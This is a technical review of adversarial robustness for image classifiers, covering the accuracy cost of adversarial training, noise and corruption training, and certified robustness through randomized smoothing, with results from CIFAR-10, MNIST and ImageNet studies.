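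Adversarial training adds altered images in a similar way. It forces the network to classify images near each training image correctly, and with few training images this can distort its answers elsewhere. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. In earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two results may be compatible, because in a 2020 theoretical model by Min and colleagues the gap first grows and then shrinks as data are added, provided the budget is small.

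If limited data cause the drop in clean accuracy, extra images should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training, a method from Carmon and colleagues that uses an ordinary classifier to label extra images for adversarial training. They proved that in linear regression without noise, a version of this method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results with and without 500,000 extra images, with robust accuracy measured by a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255.

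| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies of the robust networks, but they also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. In that comparison, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. This supports the finite-data explanation but doesn't show that more data would eliminate the loss. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined for this budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, still 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that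 the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

Some kinds of robustness do not reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its accuracy under these attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. With extra images, the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%.

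### Budgets that change the true label

The argument that people are both accurate and robust holds only if the altered image still shows the same thing. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, adversarial training teaches the network to keep answering "3". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

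Researchers tested whether they could alter MNIST digits within a perturbation budget, ε, so that people would read them differently. For each digit, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits. With ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37%, and the changes made by hand succeeded on 88%.

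Robust networks were worse than ordinary ones at detecting these changes. When people had switched to a new label at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network's label matched theirs 33% of the time, and the label from a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the program's images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, the match fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but its definition of robust accuracy counts the original label as right even when the digit has changed.

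This failure hardly affects clean accuracy on MNIST, because its digits are tidy and centred, and ambiguous shapes between digits rarely occur. On more varied data, the images around one training example could include real examples of another class. The network would then receive contradictory labels, which more data would not resolve. In the model by Min and colleagues, the trade-off remains even with infinite data when the perturbation budget is large.

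At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, excessive invariance can probably explain only part of the lost accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people, and suspect that networks trained at 32/255 are already too invariant. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, human participants judged about 7% of the test images to be invalid after an attack at 8/255.

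A smaller budget would not fully solve the problem, because norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has an l2 norm of 19, the same as faint noise over the whole picture. A network can't keep its label the same under every change of that size and also recognize the pineapple. Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained with large budgets still matched them less often than an ordinary network did.

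### Uneven losses across classes

An average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 could mean that all ten classes lose 7.9 points, or that seven lose 1 point each and three lose 24. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites studies in which adversarially trained networks had uneven clean and robust accuracy across classes, and one showing that adversarial training can itself cause severe differences. The largest losses are probably in classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, because a small change to an image can more easily make a classifier mistake one for the other.

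The survey reports that giving the weaker classes more weight during training, an obvious remedy, reduced overall performance. Yang and colleagues warn that average accuracy can also hide a failure on a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by only one percentage point. They suggest requiring good accuracy on each class separately.

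### Methods that aim to reduce the loss

Several recent papers claim to improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) begins with images near the decision boundary, defined as those for which an attack can change the classifier's answer using less than a tenth of the allowed perturbation. Reducing the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images destroyed much of the robustness.

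RAAT therefore uses weaker attacks on the images near the boundary. It also takes two versions of each image, for example with different crops, attacks both, and blends the results. It then adds a penalty that grows the more the network's output for this blend differs from the blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions. This encourages the output to change gradually between the two versions.

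The table compares RAAT with other methods on a small network, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. RAAT here builds on ReBAT, an earlier method against robust overfitting.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.5% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 25.8% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.1% | 50.7% | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.3% | 50.8% | 56.4% | 27.6% |
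| RAAT with ReBAT (2026) | 82.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 28.1% |

RAAT beats ReBAT and RPAT on all four measures, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. But PGD training with weight averaging still has the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, so RAAT is more robust than that simple baseline but less accurate on clean images. On a larger network, without ReBAT, RAAT had 87.5% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PGD training had 87.5% and 51.0%. An ordinary network of that design reaches 96.0% clean accuracy, so nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy remains.

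Other recent results are similar in size. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) proposes PIAT, which blends the network's weights from successive stages of training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 56.0% clean and 26.1% robust accuracy. With the same network design, Wang and colleagues measured 56.6% and 25.0% for PGD training, and 58.5% and 25.7% for RAAT. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a larger gain for a new training loss, which beat TRADES by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-70-16. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, however, reports better robustness with a "modest decrease" in clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off.

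A different approach is to mix the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, does this. It has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined for the l-infinity budget, at about 95.2%, which is still 4.3 points below the best ordinary model.

Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one can improve accuracy on clean images because the ordinary classifier corrects some of the robust one's mistakes. Suppose the final probabilities are 60% of the robust classifier's plus 40% of the ordinary classifier's. On a clean picture of a cat, the ordinary classifier gives "cat" a probability of almost 1. If the robust classifier wrongly rates "dog" above "cat", the mixture still answers "cat" as long as the gap between those two probabilities is less than 0.67. Under attack, the ordinary classifier may give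 "dog" a probability of almost 1. The mixture then answers "cat" only if the robust classifier's probability for "cat" is more than 0.67 above its probability for "dog".

The threshold is the same in both cases because it depends only on the weights (0.4/0.6 = 0.67). The mixture therefore works well if the robust classifier is usually unsure when it is wrong on clean images and confident when it is right under attack. If it were similarly confident in those two situations, mixing would improve clean accuracy only by reducing robustness.

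## What does training on random noise achieve?

Noise training adds random noise to the training images instead of searching for the worst change, so it needs no more gradient computations than ordinary training. It makes networks much better at classifying noisy pictures and somewhat better with other kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression. But it gives little protection against PGD, and it often makes networks worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast pictures.

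The usual version draws every pixel change independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and keeps the original label. The objective is

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This is the min-max objective of adversarial training with an average over δ in place of the maximum.

### A penalty on the gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that a little noise has nearly the same effect as a penalty on how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Take a network with one output f(x), a target value t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the input. For small noise,

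f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ Σ_ij δ_i δ_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Each δ_i averages to zero, and so does the product of two different ones, while δ_i² averages to σ². To order σ², this leaves

average loss ≈ ½(f(x) − t)² + ½σ²‖g‖² + ½σ²(f(x) − t)h

where h is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂x_i². The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the squared length of the gradient. The third term can be negative, but it drops out at the minimum. With squared error, the best output for an input is the average of its possible targets, and the noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order σ². At the optimum, f(x) − t is therefore of order σ² on average, which makes the third term of order σ⁴. (Bishop's printed formula has the third term at half its correct size, which makes no difference to the result.)

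The derivation requires small noise with zero mean, equal variance in every pixel and no correlation between pixels. It also assumes a very large dataset, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and training that gets close to the minimum. Early in training, the third term can still matter.

Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy. For a linear classifier with two classes, the penalty is ½σ²p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of either class. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the average loss by about 0.00004, while the worst change of 8/255 per value raises the loss by 0.48. Noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so its effects on the loss mostly cancel, leaving a small increase due to the curvature of the loss.

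Researchers use much stronger noise than the derivation allows. A standard deviation of 0.1, for example, is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, also tried penalising the gradient directly on CIFAR-10. Even when tuned, the penalty had limited benefit on damaged images, and they concluded that a gradient penalty can't explain the gains from noise training.

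### Why random changes are a weak test

In the earlier linear example, the worst change moves the score √3,072 (about 55) times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this result for non-linear classifiers and the l2 norm. If an image has d values and the shortest change that alters its label has length r, a change in a random direction typically must have length about √d × r to alter the label.

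They also studied an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The shortest successful change then has a length of about √(d/m) × r. With 31 random directions out of 3,072, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, so a perturbation can be almost entirely random and still be dangerous.

The theorem assumes that the decision boundary between the predicted class and each nearby class is smooth and almost flat. A random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary and meets it only far from the image, so even a slight bend matters. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, a ball with a radius of more than 15,000 × r must be able to touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The theorem allows sharp corners where several classes meet, because the assumption applies to each pair of classes separately.

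Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this curvature directly, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat. They also compared the predicted and measured lengths on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m between d/100 and d. On average, the measured lengths were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This strongly supports the formula in that range, but they did not make the comparison for a single random direction, where the theorem's bounds are also loosest.

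Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling for other kinds of noise, provided that a linear classifier's weights are random. This condition matters for l-infinity changes because, if a classifier's score depended on only one pixel, a random change of plus or minus ε would move the score just as far as the worst change.

Average error under noise is still a useful measure if the concern is random disturbances. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the test data and report a level that the network's average error stays below with 95% probability. Plotting this level against the strength of the noise shows how much noise the network can tolerate before its error starts to grow quickly. They used small networks with ordinary training,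 including one for MNIST. The measure gives no information about deliberately chosen perturbations.

### Noise training against PGD

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took an ordinary ImageNet network and trained it further with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on half of the images. They then attacked it with gradient-based methods, including PGD:

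| Training | Clean accuracy | l2, 0.12 | l-infinity, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training raised accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 10 points without reducing clean accuracy. But these attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness step and about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet limit. Even so, the noise-trained network lost 47 points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained network lost 2. Rusak and colleagues ran this test only to check that noise training didn't make the network easier to attack, so the results are not evidence of a useful defence.

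The "learned noise" comes from a second, small network trained to produce the most confusing noise it could, drawing the noise for each pixel independently and without seeing the image. This noise fooled the ordinary network at a median l2 norm of about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Training against the learned noise raised these figures to 95 and 137, but accuracy under l-infinity attacks was only half a point higher than after training on Gaussian noise. Training on independent noise, even noise designed to confuse the network, is evidently a poor substitute for training on changes chosen for a particular image.

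Adding noise only when the network classifies an image works even less well. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, first used attacks that ignored the defence and reduced accuracy to zero. Adding noise to the attacked images restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. These attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, so they stop just past the decision boundary, and a little noise often pushes the image back. An attacker can go further past the boundary, and with enough steps an adaptive attack brought accuracy back to zero.

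Dziedzic and Krishnan got better results by adding noise to every layer of a network during both training and testing. But an attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws lowered the network's accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD. They concluded that the randomness was partly hiding the gradients, so the remaining robustness may also be overstated. Noise training is more reliably useful in randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and can prove that the result is stable.

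### Blur, fog and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to test networks on common kinds of image damage instead of worst-case changes. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as low contrast and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C leaves out rotations, shifts and partly hidden objects.

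Kireev and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C and a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. AugMix, the main alternative to noise in this comparison, alters each training image with several chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of brightness levels, and blends the results. Training can also penalize the network for giving different outputs for different versions of an image.

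| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
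| AugMix with penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

AugMix with the penalty had the highest accuracy on corrupted images on both datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training with noise on half the images came closer to AugMix's accuracy on corrupted images than adversarial training did, but noise is also one of the four groups of corruptions in the test. Rusak and colleagues therefore left that group out of one comparison on the full ImageNet-C. In that comparison, noise training raised accuracy from 42.3% to 47.1%, while AugMix reached 50.4%. So noise training helps with other kinds of damage, but less than the full benchmark suggests. They also chose the strength of the noise by its results on ImageNet-C itself, which probably inflated its accuracy a little.

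The adversarially trained networks in the table did well only because Kireev and colleagues chose small budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, l-infinity training with a budget of 1/255 reached 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly less than ordinary training, because it lowers accuracy on clean images too much. This helps explain why earlier results differed on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Rusak and colleagues, for example, tested an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 10 points below that of an ordinary network.

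Adding noise to every image works less well because the network can adapt to a particular amount of noise. Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√3,072, which is 2.8 for σ = 0.05. The network therefore trains on a thin shell around each image, and training doesn't require it to do well closer to the image. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network with σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher on cleaner images. Leaving half the images clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because its budget allows any perturbation within the ball around the image.

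Averages over all corruptions also hide large losses on individual ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give results for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The table shows some of these results for an ordinary network, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD | Noise |
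|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, the PGD network 55.3% and the noise-trained network 19.4%. A likely reason is that PGD training and noise training both teach a network to ignore faint differences between pixels, and in fog or at low contrast those differences are all that is left of the object.

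The benefit can also be surprisingly specific to the noise used in training. Ford and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. But on the public version of ImageNet-C, which stores its images as JPEG files, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%, even though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and use old networks, so the absolute accuracies are out of date. Rusak and colleagues already cited evidence that larger networks and more training data considerably improve accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues note that better results on artificial damage don't always carry over to real photographs taken under different conditions.

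### Do errors in noise explain adversarial examples?

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are not a separate mystery, because they follow from the ordinary mistakes that networks make on noisy images. For a linear classifier, this is exact. If it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

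where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. A classifier that gets 99% of very noisy copies right can therefore still have an error very close to the clean image.

Real networks roughly follow this formula. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear prediction, but the match is looser for some images. With noise of σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack not aimed at any particular class found an "indri"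 (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024.

They also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for every classifier. It implies that if a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. But the theorem doesn't limit how far the clean image can be from an error. A classifier could be right about every point up to 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every point beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies, and most copies would be close to an error, but the clean image would be 5.71 away from one. For clean images, the argument therefore rests on the observation that networks behave roughly like linear classifiers.

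The formula also helps explain why noise training gives so little protection. At σ = 0.1, a linear classifier with no error within the usual l2 budget of 0.5 would misclassify at most one noisy copy of an image in 3.5 million. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at that noise level, it misclassified at least one copy in 1,000 for about 40% of the test images. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31. Training longer on noise wouldn't necessarily help. With σ = 0.15, a network labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, a gap similar to the one in adversarial training.

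The two kinds of error need not be linked in a network that is far from linear. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer works as a set of thresholds, resists small changes but classifies noisy digits less accurately than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%.

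Despite such exceptions, testing on noise can be a quick way to identify suspect defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only seemed to work because they hid gradients from attacks. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this test would have cast doubt on them before anyone designed a stronger attack.

Errors on clean images are a much poorer guide to adversarial examples than errors on noisy images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial image task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could approximate unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacks to images that the task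 could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary. Noise training worked far better here than on ImageNet, perhaps because the network had practically unlimited data.

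## How can agreement under noise prove that an answer is stable?

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough majority, a theorem guarantees that no l2 change below a certain length, the certified radius, can alter the result. The guarantee holds for any network and any method of attack. But the proof doesn't involve the true label, so a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius.

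### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image x. Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels such a noisy copy "cat". The smoothed classifier answers with the most probable label. If p is above one half, it answers "cat" for x and for every image within an l2 distance of less than

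R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

Ford and colleagues could use the same formula only to predict roughly how far an ordinary network's input is from the nearest error, but for the smoothed classifier the formula gives a guarantee, however irregular the base classifier is.

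Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length r. The noisy copies then scatter around x + δ instead of x, and "cat" must still be the most common answer among them. The only known fact is that "cat" has a share p of the copies around x, so the proof must hold for the least favourable base classifier that fits this fact.

That classifier has to answer "cat" for a share p of the copies of x, and it does the most damage by giving that answer at the points least likely to be copies of the altered image rather than of the original. This likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst base classifier therefore answers "cat" for everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and gives another label beyond it.

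In the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve. To leave a share p of the copies on the "cat" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the image by r towards the boundary reduces the share of "cat" to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share of "cat" answers to 61%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. A change of 0.8 reduces it to 38%, so "cat" is no longer the majority answer. For any other base classifier with the same p, the share after a change of the same length is at least as high.

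Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier could be this worst case. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R is the exact distance to its decision boundary.

With more than two classes, the radius can be larger if the other votes are split. If p_B is the share of the runner-up, the general formula is

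R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.6 for "cat" and at most 0.1 for any other label gives a radius of 0.38, while the simpler formula gives 0.13.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, traces how such guarantees developed. Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in a database. Li and colleagues derived another from a measure of the difference between probability distributions. Both guarantees gave smaller radii for the same votes.

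### Bounding p from a finite number of votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius for that bound. Otherwise abstain.

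The second step needs new copies because the frequency of a label in the sample used to choose it tends to overstate the label's true probability. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.145 instead of the 1.163 for p = 0.99, so relying on a sample reduces the radius only slightly here.

It costs more when the vote is unanimous. If the true probability is p, the chance of n matching votes is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n):

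| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A sample of 100,000 votes can prove a radius of at most 3.81σ, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label and is therefore stable at any distance. Ten times as many votes would raise that limit by only 0.54σ.

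### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is only useful if the network classifies noisy images correctly. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it a distance of 97, while the certified radii are below 1. A network trained only on clean images has had no training examples this noisy.

Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for a version of the method that uses uniform noise and the l1 norm. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.5, training on noisy images raised certified accuracy from 10.2% to 69.8%. Without such training, certified accuracy stayed close to 10% for every radius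 up to 3, as would be expected if the network gave nearly all noisy images the same label.

Cohen and colleagues therefore train the network on images with random noise added, which does little against PGD by itself. In randomized smoothing, the network only has to classify these images correctly, and the vote over noisy copies turns this into protection against changes chosen by an attacker.

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. It averages the probability of the correct class over several noisy copies of the image, then uses PGD to search for the change that lowers this average most. The network trains on the altered image with the same noise added.

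An attack that maximises the average loss over the copies would be less effective. Suppose one change gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 on four copies, while another gives it 0.4 on all four. The first has the higher average loss, 2.38 compared with 0.92, because the classifier is extremely wrong on one copy. But the average probability is still 0.68, so the smoothed classifier would probably keep its answer. The second change lowers the average probability to 0.4, so SmoothAdv would select it.

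On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra training data. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse results. Adversarial training alone doesn't prove that an answer is stable, but the certificate remains valid because the theorem holds however the network was trained.

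### Removing the noise first

Another option is to remove the noise from each copy and then use a classifier trained on clean images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a publicly available diffusion model and an existing classifier, without further training. Diffusion models learn to remove many amounts of noise, so the researchers only had to choose the setting that matched σ.

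They ran the model for a single step, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The usual many-step process adds new noise along the way and produces sharp details that weren't in the original, which can turn the object into something else. Training on many noise levels also helped. With σ = 0.5, an existing classifier labelled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after denoising with a standard diffusion model, but only 60.1% with a model trained solely on that noise level.

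The certificates of Carlini and colleagues avoid the gradient problem that inflated the measured robustness of diffusion-based purification, because the proof doesn't use gradients. The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one base classifier.

But a denoiser never removes exactly the noise that was added. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used a PGD-like step to search for noise that the diffusion model handles badly, then trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet for four l2 radii. Each figure comes from the best σ for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in a row.

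| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoising, classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Denoising, classifier trained on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last two rows come from tests on only 100 images, so the 74% has a sampling error of about 9 points either way. The improvement over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images could easily be chance. At a radius of 3.0, the gain over their method is too large to be chance, but a 2021 method without a denoiser had already reached 23.4%.

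On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% and a clean accuracy of 91.2% after training the classifier on denoised images. At the same radius, the best network on RobustBench has 86.1% accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, but these are different classifiers, so the gap doesn't measure how loose the bound is.

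### Noise, cost and the l-infinity norm

More noise makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the picture. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 votes per image on ImageNet, with these results:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

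Without smoothing, the classifier has 88.6% clean accuracy. The zeros are due to the limit on what 10,000 votes can prove, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. (Cohen and colleagues print σ = 0.5 next to their 19% at a radius of 2.0, but 100,000 votes can only prove 1.91 at that noise level, so the result must come from σ = 1.0.)

Certification is also slow. In 2019 it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs would take 64 days. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Its method treats the network as linear near each image to calculate the effect of the noise.

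Getting an answer without a certified radius takes far fewer votes. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph but abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 votes it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often make the classifier abstain with a change just inside the certified radius, where the right label still has a majority, but a small one.

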